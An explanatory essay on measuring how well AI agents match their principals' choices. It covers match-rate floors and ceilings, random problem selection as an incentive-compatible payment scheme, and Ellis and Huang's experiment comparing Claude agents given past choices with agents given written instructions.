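The natural standard for an agent that is supposed to know someone's taste is what that person would pick. Anthropic tried this in *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to its employee market. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'.

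Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten books, the agent put 61% in the same order as its principal, compared with an average of 50% for a random ranking. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the agents traded well with what they knew, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A test of trading skill with induced values could have missed that weakness, since it would have given the agents the exact value of each book.

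When the decisions are separate choices rather than a ranking, the usual measure is the match rate, the share of decisions on which the agent and the principal independently pick the same option. To keep the principal's choices independent, Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that these choices would be used to grade the agent. Participants who knew might have stuck to their written instructions to make the agent look accurate, even where they preferred something else.

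### The floor

A match rate of 75% means little unless we know what an agent would score with no information about the person. That score is the floor, and it is often well above 50%. If 80% of travelers prefer the two-hour connection to the 19-hour wait, an agent that always books the short connection will match 80% of them without having learned anything about them.

An evaluator can measure the floor by running the same agent without the principal's instructions and history. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, this gave about 65%. The evaluator should also calculate the score from always picking the most popular option. A model's default choices may differ from most people's, so an agent that beats its own default may have learned only what people in general like.

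Comparisons with random guessing don't show how much of an agent's accuracy comes from knowing the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that receive a large record of one person's answers and predict that person's other answers. The twins correctly predicted 58% of choices between two options, which was better than random guessing. The 61% in Project Swap has the same limitation, since ranking the ten books by general popularity might also have beaten 50%.

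### The ceiling

An agent can't be expected to match a person's choice every time, because people don't always make the same choice when asked the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between the same lotteries three times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Although one randomly drawn decision counted for money, 90% of participants changed their answer to at least one question.

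Suppose that two answers to the same question agree 75% of the time. Assume that the person has a usual choice on each question, that she makes it with the same probability $p$ every time, and that her departures from it are independent. Two answers agree if both are the usual choice or neither is, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2(0.75) - 1}}{2} \approx 0.854.$$

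If a person gives the same answer 75% of the time when asked a question twice, an agent that knew her usual choice on every question would match only about 85% of her answers. The 75% is realistic. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker in which 28% of people chose differently when they faced the same choice twice. At that rate, the agent could match at most 83% of answers.

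Even 85% is probably too generous, because people are not equally inconsistent on every question. Agranov and Ortoleva saw changes almost exclusively on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Take an extreme case in which a person always gives the same answer to half the questions and in effect flips a coin on the rest. Her repeated answers still agree 75% of the time, since

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.75.$$

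But now the best possible agent matches all her answers on the easy half and half of them on the hard half, which is also 75%. With two options per question and independent answers, an agreement rate of 75% means the ceiling is between 75% and 85%.

The verdict on the agent depends heavily on where the ceiling falls in that range. Suppose the floor is 65% and the agent's match rate is 75%. If the ceiling is 85%, the agent has covered half the distance between knowing nothing about the person and knowing everything relevant, but if the ceiling is 75%, it has covered the whole distance. An evaluator can narrow the range by repeating both easy and hard questions and calculating a separate ceiling for each kind.

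The repeated questions should be far apart and unannounced. When Agranov and Ortoleva told people they would ask a question three times in a row, 71% still gave differing answers, and most of those people said they did so deliberately, often to hedge. Answers aren't independent if people switch on purpose, or if they remember an earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Such repetition makes the ceiling look higher than it is.

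Some researchers divide an agent's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins that predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their answers about 82% of the time. This ratio can exceed 100%, so it shouldn't be read as a share of the best possible score. In the 75% example, an agent that always predicted each person's usual choice could score 85.4/75, or about 114%. The ratio also doesn't account for the floor, so an agent that has no information about any individual can still score high.

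### Which decisions to include

The most informative decisions have a wide gap between the floor, which is how often an uninformed agent would match people's choices, and the ceiling, which is how often a well-informed agent could. The choice between an aisle and a window seat has a wide gap if travelers are evenly divided but each sticks to her choice. An uninformed agent would match half of them and a well-informed one nearly all. A choice between two almost identical morning flights would be useless, because travelers might choose differently the next day. A choice between two tickets doesn't help either if one is at least as good in every respect and better in some, since everyone should pick it. But a few such pairs are worth including to catch careless agents and inattentive participants.

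Ellis and Huang's participants faced 13 pairs of lotteries in each of two parts. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. The pairs in the second part resembled those in the first, but most had slightly different amounts or probabilities, and two had stakes ten times as large. These changes matter when an agent has seen the principal's earlier choices, because it could answer repeated questions correctly by copying them.

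Decisions chosen to tell agents apart may not represent the ones people ordinarily face. Most real bookings may be easy, and an agent that fails on half of the hard ones could still serve its principal well. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent will disappoint her should draw the decisions from actual searches, or weight them by how often they come up. The match rate also counts a mismatch that loses the principal $5 the same as one that loses $500. Under induced values, the evaluator can report the loss in dollars, but when the standard is people's own tastes, she has to ask them to price the options first.

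### When the principal chooses badly

The match rate treats every choice the principal makes as correct. How reasonable that is depends on why people contradict themselves. Agranov and Ortoleva describe three explanations: people's tastes change, they make mistakes, or they want to vary their choices. In the earlier example, the agent always picks the principal's usual option and matches her 85% of the time. If her tastes change from day to day, the agent chooses wrongly in 15% of decisions. If she departs from her usual choice only by mistake, the agent is always right, and she would do better to let it choose. If she wants variety, the agent should vary its choices too. But an agent that independently picked each option as often as she does would match her only about 75% of the time, so the agent that gave her what she wanted would have the lower match rate.

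Mistakes are easiest to establish when the principal agrees that she made one. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to choose between lotteries and to say whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules, then pointed out where the two conflicted. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports that 47% of those with a conflict changed their choice to fit the rule and 13% gave up the rule. An evaluator can point out such conflicts to principals and grade the agent against their revised choices. The revision should carry real consequences, and the evaluator should not hint at which answer is right, since some people will change their minds just to be agreeable.

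Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, is a questionable basis for correcting people's choices. Someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory doesn't allow this switch, because the second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. Many people make it anyway, and some would stand by it. An evaluator who marks the agent down for respecting that choice is testing whether the agent follows the theory. Dominance is a safer basis for correction, because hardly anyone defends paying more for the same thing.

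Agents don't reliably copy people's errors or correct them. The digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reproduced some human mistakes, but in one test they showed the reverse of the sunk cost fallacy, which is the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. An evaluator who compares twins with people on such questions needs to decide beforehand whether a mismatch counts for or against the twin.

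Present bias raises a harder problem, because the principal may want two incompatible things at different times. A common model of it multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor $\beta$ below 1:

$$V = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t \ge 1} \delta^t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit in period $t$ and $\delta$ is ordinary discounting. Let $\beta$ be 0.8, ignore $\delta$, and measure benefits in dollars. Offered $100 today or $110 next month, a saver compares 100 with 88 and takes the money now. Offered the same two sums a year from now and a month after that, she compares 80 with 88 and waits. If an agent manages her savings, its match rate depends on which day the evaluator asked her.

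One response is to infer the underlying preference from behavior while allowing for weakness of will. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this with a model that estimates what someone wants together with their biases and false beliefs. People reason similarly. Given evidence that someone preferred a vegetarian café, participants explained the person's later behavior mainly as giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But the inferred preference depends on the model being right about which behavior is weakness, and someone who skips the café may have wanted something else that day.

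It is simpler to ask the saver in advance whether the agent should follow the choices she makes now or those she will make on the day, and then to do as she says. If she commits the agent to her earlier plan, that plan is the standard. This leaves the judgment to her, although she may also have good reasons to keep her options open, such as the chance of an unexpected repair bill.

Grading an agent by the traveler's regret would reward it for luck. A traveler who misses a tight connection will wish she had booked another flight, even if the odds of making it were excellent when she chose. The evaluator can instead let her reconsider a day after choosing, before the trip, with the same fares and a free chance to switch. If she switches, her second choice is probably the better standard for judging what the agent booked.

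## Paying for one randomly drawn decision

Measuring a match rate takes many decisions from each principal, and the evaluator has to announce which ones will be paid. Experiments commonly pay for all of them. Healy counted 59 experiments in leading economics journals as of 2011, of which 18 paid for every decision and only eight paid for one drawn at random. But paying for every decision can change what people decide.

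### When every decision pays

Offer someone $4 for sure or a coin flip for $10 or nothing. A cautious person may well take the $4, because half the time the gamble would leave her with nothing. Now offer her the same choice ten times and pay for all ten. Ten safe choices earn $40. Ten gambles earn $50 on average, and they earn less than $40 only if she wins three or fewer of them:

$$P(X \le 3) = \frac{1 + 10 + 45 + 120}{1024} = \frac{176}{1024} \approx 0.17.$$

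Someone who would choose $4 over an even chance of $10 or nothing might sensibly gamble every time if she faced that choice ten times and was paid for all ten, even though her tastes were the same. Suppose she values total winnings of $M$ dollars at $\sqrt{M}$. For a single choice, the $4 is worth $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to her and the gamble is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$ on average. Over ten choices, always taking the $4 is worth $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$, always gambling is worth 6.97 on average, and any mixture of the two is worth less than always gambling.

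Suppose an agent has correctly learned that she would take the $4 if she faced the choice once. If the agent picks the $4 all ten times and she gambles all ten times, its match rate is zero, while an agent that always gambles would score 100%.

Pay-all doesn't affect participants this way if their caution stays the same however much they have already won. They would make the same choice whether they faced it once or ten times. But the evaluator doesn't know in advance which participants these are.

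Economists call this a portfolio effect, because the gambles are less risky together than apart. Ohio State University compares risky stocks to shoes, which are worth more as a pair than separately. Money received earlier can also change later choices. In Healy's example, a participant who has just kept $90 of a $100 windfall may be bolder in the lotteries that follow. Similarly, a traveler who will receive every ticket she picks has no use for two flights on the same morning, so her second choice depends on her first.

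The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in 1954. A hot man would like a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once he is entitled to the swim, he can no longer tell us whether he prefers a shower to a beer, only whether he prefers a swim and a shower to a swim and a beer. Savage credited the solution to a colleague, W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, a random draw picks two, and he gets the one he ranked higher.

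### The procedure

An evaluator of the flight agent could use random problem selection as follows.

1. The evaluator fixes the whole list of decisions, say 20 choices between itineraries, and the chance of drawing each one.
2. Before the first choice, the participant learns that exactly one decision will count, how the draw will work, and that she will receive whatever she chose in that decision.
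3. She makes each choice on its own screen.
4. After the last choice, she rolls a 20-sided die.
5. The evaluator carries out her choice in the decision that comes up. If she chose a lottery, a second die settles whether she wins.
6. Her other 19 choices have no consequences.

At decision 7, she can reason that her answer matters only if the die lands on 7, and that none of her other answers will matter then. So she may as well pick the ticket she wants.

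### Why truthful choices are best

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy worked out when this reasoning holds in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018). In their model, as Healy presents it, a full set of answers is a plan that says what the participant will receive under each result of the draw. They call each possible result a state. Write $f(\omega)$ for what plan $f$ gives her in state $\omega$, $\succsim$ for her preferences over the things she might receive, and $\succsim^*$ for her preferences over whole plans. Her preferences satisfy statewise monotonicity if

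$$f(\omega) \succsim g(\omega) \text{ for every } \omega \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f \succsim^* g,$$

and if she strictly prefers $f$ whenever it is also strictly better in some state. In other words, she never turns down a plan that is at least as good whatever the die shows.

The theorem is that random problem selection is incentive compatible for anyone whose preferences satisfy this condition, provided every decision has some chance of being drawn. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be a person's favorite options in three decisions, and let $y_2$ and $y_3$ be options she likes less in the second and third.

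| Answers | Die picks decision 1 | Die picks decision 2 | Die picks decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| Untruthful in decision 2 | $x_1$ | $y_2$ | $x_3$ |
| Untruthful in decisions 2 and 3 | $x_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |

An untruthful answer replaces a favorite with something worse in one column and leaves the other columns unchanged. The top row is therefore at least as good as any other row in every column and better in at least one, so by monotonicity she prefers it. The same argument applies to any number of decisions.

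Azrieli and colleagues also proved that if experimenters assume nothing about how people value plans, no payment rule is incentive compatible for more than one decision. If they assume only monotonicity, random problem selection is nearly the only incentive compatible rule. Experimenters may add draws that pay a fixed sum, or draws that pay for a choice the participant never made but that her other answers determine.

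Pay-all needs a different assumption, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top". A participant's favorites from each decision, taken together, must be the bundle she likes best:

$$\{x_1, \dots, x_k\} \succ^* \{y_1, \dots, y_k\} \text{ for every other set of choices } y_1, \dots, y_k.$$

The woman with the coin flips violates it. She prefers the $4 in each separate decision, but she would rather have ten gambles than ten payments of $4.

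Monotonicity can fail as well. Someone who faces many decisions may fall back on an easy default. A participant who cares about fairness might favor herself in one decision and a stranger in another, so that each has a chance. Repeated questions carry a similar risk, because someone who deliberately varies her answers lets the roll of the die determine which one counts.

### People who merge the draw with the gamble

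Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987) raised the best-known objection to random problem selection. It concerns people who treat the experimenter's draw as part of the lotteries they are choosing between.

Recall the person who breaks expected utility theory by preferring a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 but a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, a version of the Allais paradox. Put the first pair into an experiment with four decisions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, let the other three pay nothing. Her overall chances are then

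$$\text{take the \$30: } \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = 25\% \text{ chance of } \$30,$$

$$\text{take the gamble: } \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.8 = 20\% \text{ chance of } \$45.$$

If she cares only about her overall chances, she is in effect choosing from the second pair, so she takes the gamble. Economists say that a person who chooses this way "reduces" compound lotteries. The evaluator then wrongly records that she prefers the gamble to $30, and marks down an agent that would have taken the $30 for her. If she instead asks herself what she would want if this decision were drawn, which economists call isolation, she takes the $30.

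Holt's problem can arise even without decisions that pay nothing. Let $L$ be a coin flip for $3 or nothing, and suppose someone prefers $2 to $L$ and $L$ to $1. She chooses between $L$ and $1 and then between $L$ and $2, and each decision is equally likely to be the one that is paid. If she answers truthfully, choosing $L$ and then $2, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. If she pretends to prefer $1 to $L$, she gets $1 or $2 with equal chances. Pretending lowers her average payment by 25 cents but removes the risk of getting nothing, and some people who put extra weight on the worst outcome will prefer it.

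Karni and Safra found the same trouble when people state prices for lotteries, and proved that it can be ruled out only if people obey expected utility theory. Many economists concluded that random problem selection works only for such people. That would have been awkward, since experimenters often use random problem selection to test expected utility theory.

The 2018 paper answers that Karni and Safra had also assumed that people reduce compound lotteries. Monotonicity by itself does not require expected utility. It conflicts with Allais-type preferences only in people who also make this reduction, and several theories that allow the Allais paradox, including original prospect theory, describe people who don't. In *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (2020), Azrieli and colleagues repeated the analysis for draws with known odds, such as a fair die. An untruthful answer then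 shifts probability from something the participant likes more to something she likes less, so she will answer truthfully as long as she dislikes such shifts.

That is a weak requirement when the options are plain goods. To violate it, a traveler choosing between two tickets would have to prefer a smaller chance of the better ticket, and even people who weight probabilities oddly don't usually want that. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to tests of an agent on lotteries than to tests on flights or books.

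Evidence on how many people reduce compound lotteries is reassuring but indirect. Halevy (2007) had people price $2 bets on urns, some with known contents and some with contents determined by a draw. According to Healy, only 17% gave prices consistent with reduction, and nearly all of them were also indifferent between known and unknown odds, as the standard theory requires. Only 1% of all participants reduced and violated that part of the theory. But the experiment tested responses to unknown odds rather than the Allais paradox, and Halevy paid for all four prices, which could have distorted the prices people gave.

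### What the experiments found

The obvious test is to give some people a single decision that is sure to count, give others the same decision among several, and compare their answers. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015), in *Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk*, gave participants the same five pairs of lotteries under several payment rules. They found that the risk people appeared willing to take differed greatly between rules, and concluded that people do not isolate their decisions. On this view, the safe design is to ask each participant for one decision and pay for it.

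Healy objects that people who see one pair of lotteries and people who see five may differ for another reason, which is that the extra pairs can change how the first one looks. A cleaner comparison shows everyone all five pairs and tells one group in advance which of them will count. Cox and colleagues added such a group at a referee's request. A statistical model of the results still shows differences between that group and some of the others, but Healy, going through the choices pair by pair, found none that were significant. (Healy is a party to this dispute as well as a commentator on it.)

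In *Separated decisions*, Brown and Healy (2018) gave participants 20 choices and compared paying for one randomly drawn row with paying only for row 14. When participants saw all the rows in one table, the two payment methods led to different answers in row 14. When each row had its own screen and the rows came in random order, the difference disappeared. People contradicted themselves more often on separate screens. Brown and Healy think these contradictions reflect people's real preferences, and Healy argues that the table hides them by prompting people to pick one point at which to switch. If they are right, having fewer contradictions is not a reason to prefer the table.

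Showing each choice on a separate screen is not always enough. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, ran the largest of these tests, with 1,003 people online. Participants first made 24 choices, one at a time, knowing there was an even chance that one of these, drawn at random, would determine their bonus. They then made one more choice, which repeated an earlier question. Just before it, half of them learned that this last choice alone would determine their bonus, and the other half learned that it would not count. The results for the four repeated questions were as follows.

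| Share who chose | One of many, drawn at random | Sure to count | Sure not to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure over an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| The same $5, when a first draw gave a 25% chance of reaching this pair | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| A 25% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| The figure with more black dots, for $6 rather than $1 | 61% | 84% | 49% |

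The random draw made no detectable difference to the first two questions and a large difference to the last two. The dots are especially informative because everyone wants the $6, so neither unusual tastes nor reduction can explain the errors. People just didn't count as carefully. They spent a median of 20 seconds on the dots when the question was one of many and 57 seconds when it was sure to count. Each of the first 24 choices had a 1 in 48 chance of paying, so being right instead of wrong was worth an average of

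$$\frac{\$6 - \$1}{48} \approx 10 \text{ cents}.$$

Inattention may explain the third question too. The two lotteries are hard to compare, and people who knew their answer would not count split almost evenly. The draw changed answers only on the questions where removing payment altogether also changed them. The exact size of the effect on the third question is uncertain. When Calford and Chakraborty asked a separate group to make just one choice, which was sure to count, 64% took the safer lottery, about halfway between 54% and 75%.

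Careless answers of this kind would make an agent look worse than it is, because no agent can predict a guess. They also make people look less rational. The first and third questions together test expected utility theory, which says people should take the safer option in both or neither. When one randomly drawn decision was paid, 59% of people followed this prediction. The figure rose to 69% when Calford and Chakraborty instead used answers to the third question that were certain to count for payment.

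Of the 13 earlier studies that Calford and Chakraborty classify, six are consistent with incentive compatibility, five are not, and two have mixed results. Most of these studies were small, so a finding of no difference is often weak evidence. Random problem selection seems to work well for simple questions about familiar tastes and less well for questions that take effort.

A single-decision design avoids the problem at a price. With 500 principals who make one choice each, a match rate of 75% has a margin of error of

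$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 3.8 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is precise enough for many purposes. But the evaluator has to recruit 500 people, can't measure how consistent any of them is, and has no record of past choices from which an agent could learn. Calford and Chakraborty's method is a useful compromise. The evaluator runs the usual long list of decisions, repeats one of them at the end with certain payment for half the participants, and checks whether the answers change.

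### Unknown odds, and drawing the decision first

Random problem selection can also hide people's dislike of unknown odds. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. In one decision, a participant can bet on red from this urn for $2.10 or on red from a half-red, half-blue urn for $2.00. The other decision offers the same bets on blue. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would pick the half-and-half urn in either decision alone. But if she picks the unknown urn both times, exactly one of her two bets will win whatever color is drawn, and a coin flip decides which bet counts. That gives her a 50% chance of $2.10, which is better than a 50% chance of $2.00, so she appears comfortable with unknown odds even though she dislikes them.

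This could happen in an evaluation of agents. If one question offers a prize when agent A finds the cheaper fare and another offers a prize when agent B does, a participant who knows nothing about either agent can accept both bets and be sure of winning one prize.

It is unclear how often people combine their decisions into a single problem. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimated that about half of those who disliked unknown odds did so. Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, found no such distortion, either in their own experiment or when they repeated the main part of the earlier one.

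A possible remedy is to draw the decision before the participant chooses, without telling her the result. Baillon and his coauthors proposed this in *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, and proved that it can restore incentive compatibility for people who think of the draw as coming first. But people may not think that way. Healy notes that participants in two experiments behaved much the same whether the coin flip came before or after their choices. Still, drawing first takes little extra effort. In the Prince method, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, each participant starts with a sealed envelope containing the decision that will count, and her answers are instructions for what to do with it.

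The envelope also solves a problem with follow-up questions, which many agents ask to learn what someone likes. Suppose a traveler picks one of three tickets and then one of the remaining two, and each pick is equally likely to count. If she is truthful, she has an equal chance of getting her favorite or her second favorite. Picking her second favorite first and her favorite second gives her the same chances, so she has no reason to be truthful. If the second pick is more likely to count, she does better by lying. When the envelope already holds a particular pair of tickets, her answers can't change which pair it is.

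### How many decisions, and how much is at stake

Each decision the evaluator adds to the list makes the others less likely to count, which economists call dilution. On a fixed budget, paying for every decision doesn't raise the average stake, though economists sometimes cite dilution as a reason to do it. Suppose the evaluator can spend $20 on each participant and asks for 20 decisions. Pay-all can put $1 at stake in each decision, while random problem selection can put $20 at stake with a 1 in 20 chance that the decision counts, which is also $1 on average. To raise that average, the evaluator needs a shorter list or a larger budget.

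The right length of the list therefore depends on how much work each question takes. At a 1 in 48 chance of payment, people still gave their usual answer to a question about a sure $5, but they no longer counted dots properly. Comparing two itineraries with different layovers, baggage rules and refund terms is probably more like counting dots. An evaluator could ask 40 simple questions about seats and departure times in one session, and only eight about whole itineraries in another.

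Some experimenters save money by paying only some participants. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, about 450 people decided how to split the £97, but only a lottery winner's decision took effect. The experimenters told participants that the money was real and that the study involved no deception. If there was a single winner, choosing to give away £10 more cost each person about two pence on average. This low cost could have raised donations in every group and could also have hidden differences between them.

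Several comparisons suggest that paying only a fraction of participants does little harm. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2023), in *Incentives and payment mechanisms in preference elicitation*, cite one bargaining experiment in which it made no difference whether everyone or only two people in 20 received their earnings. In their own experiment, 2,575 people stated the price at which they would sell a card that the experimenters would otherwise buy back for $1 or $3. The chance of being paid ranged from 1 in 500 to certainty, and some people answered hypothetically. The experimenters also varied whether they paid for one decision or for all. None of these variations detectably affected the prices.

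That result is weaker support than it seems. A participant should ask for what the card is worth to her, but in one version of the task, people who were certain to be paid asked for about $1.46 for the $1 card. Many of them evidently misunderstood the task, and a larger chance of payment can't correct a misunderstanding. Even hypothetical answers were no different from paid ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which payment does matter.

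Paying one participant in four can also distort the choices of people with Allais-type preferences, just as drawing one decision in four can. The woman who would take a sure $30 might choose the gamble instead if she has only a 25% chance of being paid.

In their review *Experimental methods: Pay one or pay all* (2016), Charness, Gneezy and Halladay concluded that paying for a subset of decisions or participants works at least as well as paying for everything, and sometimes better. Paying for everything is still reasonable when the decisions don't interact, as when a participant earns a few cents for each factual question she gets right. This rule is simpler to explain, and participants' earnings depend less on chance.

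Several linked choices sometimes amount to a single decision. Healy makes this point about repeated games against the same opponent, where an early move affects everything that follows, so the experimenter should pay for one whole game instead of one round. The same applies to an agent that bargains over several rounds or manages a portfolio. A principal who will hold ten investments in real life cares about their combined risk, so the evaluator should let her choose between whole portfolios and pay for one of those choices, drawn at random. In Anthropic's market, the unit was likewise a complete run with all its deals.

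### Putting the agent's decisions into the draw

So far the participant has made every decision on the list herself. To give her a reason to instruct an agent well, the evaluator adds the agent's decisions to the draw. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, each participant had four sets of choices for the same 13 pairs of lotteries. These were her own set, one from each version of the agent (past choices or written instructions), and one from whichever version she had picked to act for her. The first draw selected a set and the second selected a pair, so each single decision had a chance of

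$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{13} = \frac{1}{52}$$

of determining her bonus.

She has more reason to take care over the instruction than over any one of her own choices, even though the evaluator will judge the agents against those choices. Suppose each wrong choice costs her $2 if it counts. One careless choice of her own then costs her an average of $2/52, or about 4 cents. A careless instruction can make the agent choose wrongly on several pairs. If it causes three wrong choices, it costs her an average of about 12 cents, or 23 cents if she also picks that agent to act for her.

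An evaluator who worries about this can change the odds, because the theorem only requires that every decision have some chance of counting. If the participant's own set is drawn with probability 1/2 and each of the other sets with probability 1/6, each of her own choices counts with probability 1/26 and each of the agents' choices with probability 1/78. The participant should know these odds before she starts.

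Unlike an ordinary choice, an instruction also affects 13 possible payments together. Wording that makes the agent bolder might improve its choice on one pair and worsen it on another, so that neither version of the instruction is better in every state. Monotonicity then doesn't determine which version the participant should prefer. It implies only that she should not give an instruction that would lead the agent to choose worse than another would on some pairs and better on none. To be sure of avoiding that, she would need to know how the agent will interpret what she writes.

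The evaluator should run the agents and save their choices before making the draw. Otherwise, if an agent chooses differently on a second run, it is unclear which choice the participant is owed, and the evaluator could be tempted to rerun the agent until it picks something cheap.

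## Having people instruct the agent and receive what it chooses

A traveler has a reason to write a careful instruction only if an agent will act on it and she will take the flight it books. An evaluator can arrange this as follows:

1. The traveler chooses between a dozen pairs of itineraries, which gives the evaluator a record of her tastes.
2. She writes an instruction for an agent that will later choose between new itineraries for her. She hasn't seen these yet.
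3. The agent reads her instruction and chooses. The evaluator saves its choices without showing them to her.
4. She chooses between the same new itineraries herself.
5. The evaluator draws one decision at random from her choices and the agent's, so that no decision changes what another is worth to her, and books that ticket.

She writes her instructions before seeing the new itineraries because otherwise she could just list her answers, and the evaluator would not learn whether she can describe her tastes. She makes her own choices before seeing the agent's so that she can't copy them.

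Writing the instruction first also has a drawback. Once a participant has put a rule into words, she may follow it in her own choices, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is. An evaluator can check for this by having some participants choose without writing an instruction and comparing the two groups' choices.

### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang ran this design with lotteries in early 2026, recruiting Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They analyzed data from 267 of the 296 people who finished. They dropped six whose instructions revealed nothing about their preferences (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into the box, since an AI might have written it. On average, participants took 27 minutes and earned $12, including $5 for finishing.

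Participants first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, while the screen showed summary figures such as the average payment. They then wrote their instruction with those choices still in view. They had to stay on that screen for at least 60 seconds, so rushing saved little time. Ellis and Huang gave no sample instructions, because participants might have stuck too closely to them.

Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, then chose one option from each of 13 new pairs on each participant's behalf. One agent received the participant's 13 earlier choices, and the other received the written instruction. They matched the participant's own choices at the following rates.

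| Information given to the agent | All 13 pairs | Easy | Hard | Tests of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 74% | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Written instruction | 71% | 95% | 66% | 66% |

The three-point difference overall is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Compared with the 65% floor, the written instruction added about six points and the past choices about nine, so the difference is more substantial than it looks next to 74%.

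To see whether Claude had made good use of the past choices, Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model to the same data. In its usual form, the model gives a prize of $x$ dollars the value

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r},$$

where a larger $r$ means a more cautious person. It then puts the probability of choosing lottery A over lottery B at

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (EU_A - EU_B)}}.$$

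Here $EU$ is the average value of a lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities, and $\lambda$ describes how reliably the person picks the lottery with the higher average. With $r$ and $\lambda$ estimated from each participant's first 13 choices, the model matched 75% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%. A more flexible model that allows for the Allais paradox gave similar results.

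The 13 choices may hold little more information than these methods extracted, or people's choices may vary too much for anyone to predict them better. Ellis and Huang did not ask the same question twice, so they couldn't estimate how far any agent could have raised the match rate above 75%.

The agent did as well with two of the 13 choices as with the written instruction, if both came from the hard pairs or both from the pairs that tested expected utility. Two easy choices raised the match rate only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way. Two choices would probably be less informative about flights. Lotteries differ mainly in risk and average payment, whereas two choices between itineraries might reveal nothing about a traveler's feelings about night flights or checked bags, which she could mention in a sentence.

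### Why the written instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang next had Claude write the instructions, based on each participant's first 13 choices and the same directions the participant had received. An agent that read Claude's text matched 73% of the new choices, significantly more than the 71% for people's own text and about the same as an agent given the choices themselves. So a written description can carry nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. People wrote much more often about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote much more often about "expected value".

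Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. That is plausible, but the participants may also not have thought it worth the trouble. Closing the three-point gap means matching about 0.4 more choices out of 13. At the 1 in 52 odds worked out earlier, and again supposing that a wrong choice costs $2 when it counts, a better instruction was worth

$$0.39 \times \frac{\$2}{52} \approx 1.5 \text{ cents},$$

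or 3 cents to someone who also picked that agent to act for her. Few people would spend another five minutes writing for that. Raising the chance that the agent's choices count, for a randomly chosen half of participants, would help separate inability from lack of effort. If the better-paid half wrote no better instructions, inability would be the likelier explanation.

The gap was larger for people whose initial choices departed more often from expected utility theory. The two agents did about equally well for people with no departures. Each departure, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the agent given the written instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent given past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory have more to explain. Someone who follows it only has to say how cautious she is, while someone who also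 gives extra weight to small chances has to describe that too.

### Choosing which agent to send

Before seeing the new lotteries, participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. The agent with past choices was the better match for 46% of participants, the agent with the written instruction was the better match for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Among participants for whom one agent was the better match, 56% had chosen that agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.133).

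Thirteen questions are too few, however, to show reliably which agent suits a given person. Each question had two options, so whenever the agents disagreed, exactly one of them matched the participant. They disagreed on 25% of questions, or about three in 13. If $w$ is the share of disagreements in which the agent with past choices was right, its overall advantage of 3.4 points (before rounding) means that

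$$0.25\,\big(w - (1 - w)\big) = 0.034, \quad \text{so} \quad w \approx 0.57.$$

If these odds were the same for every participant and every question in a 13-question test, luck alone would put the agent with past choices ahead for about 49% of people, behind for 30%, and tied for 22%. The actual figures are so close to these that most of the apparent differences between people could be luck.

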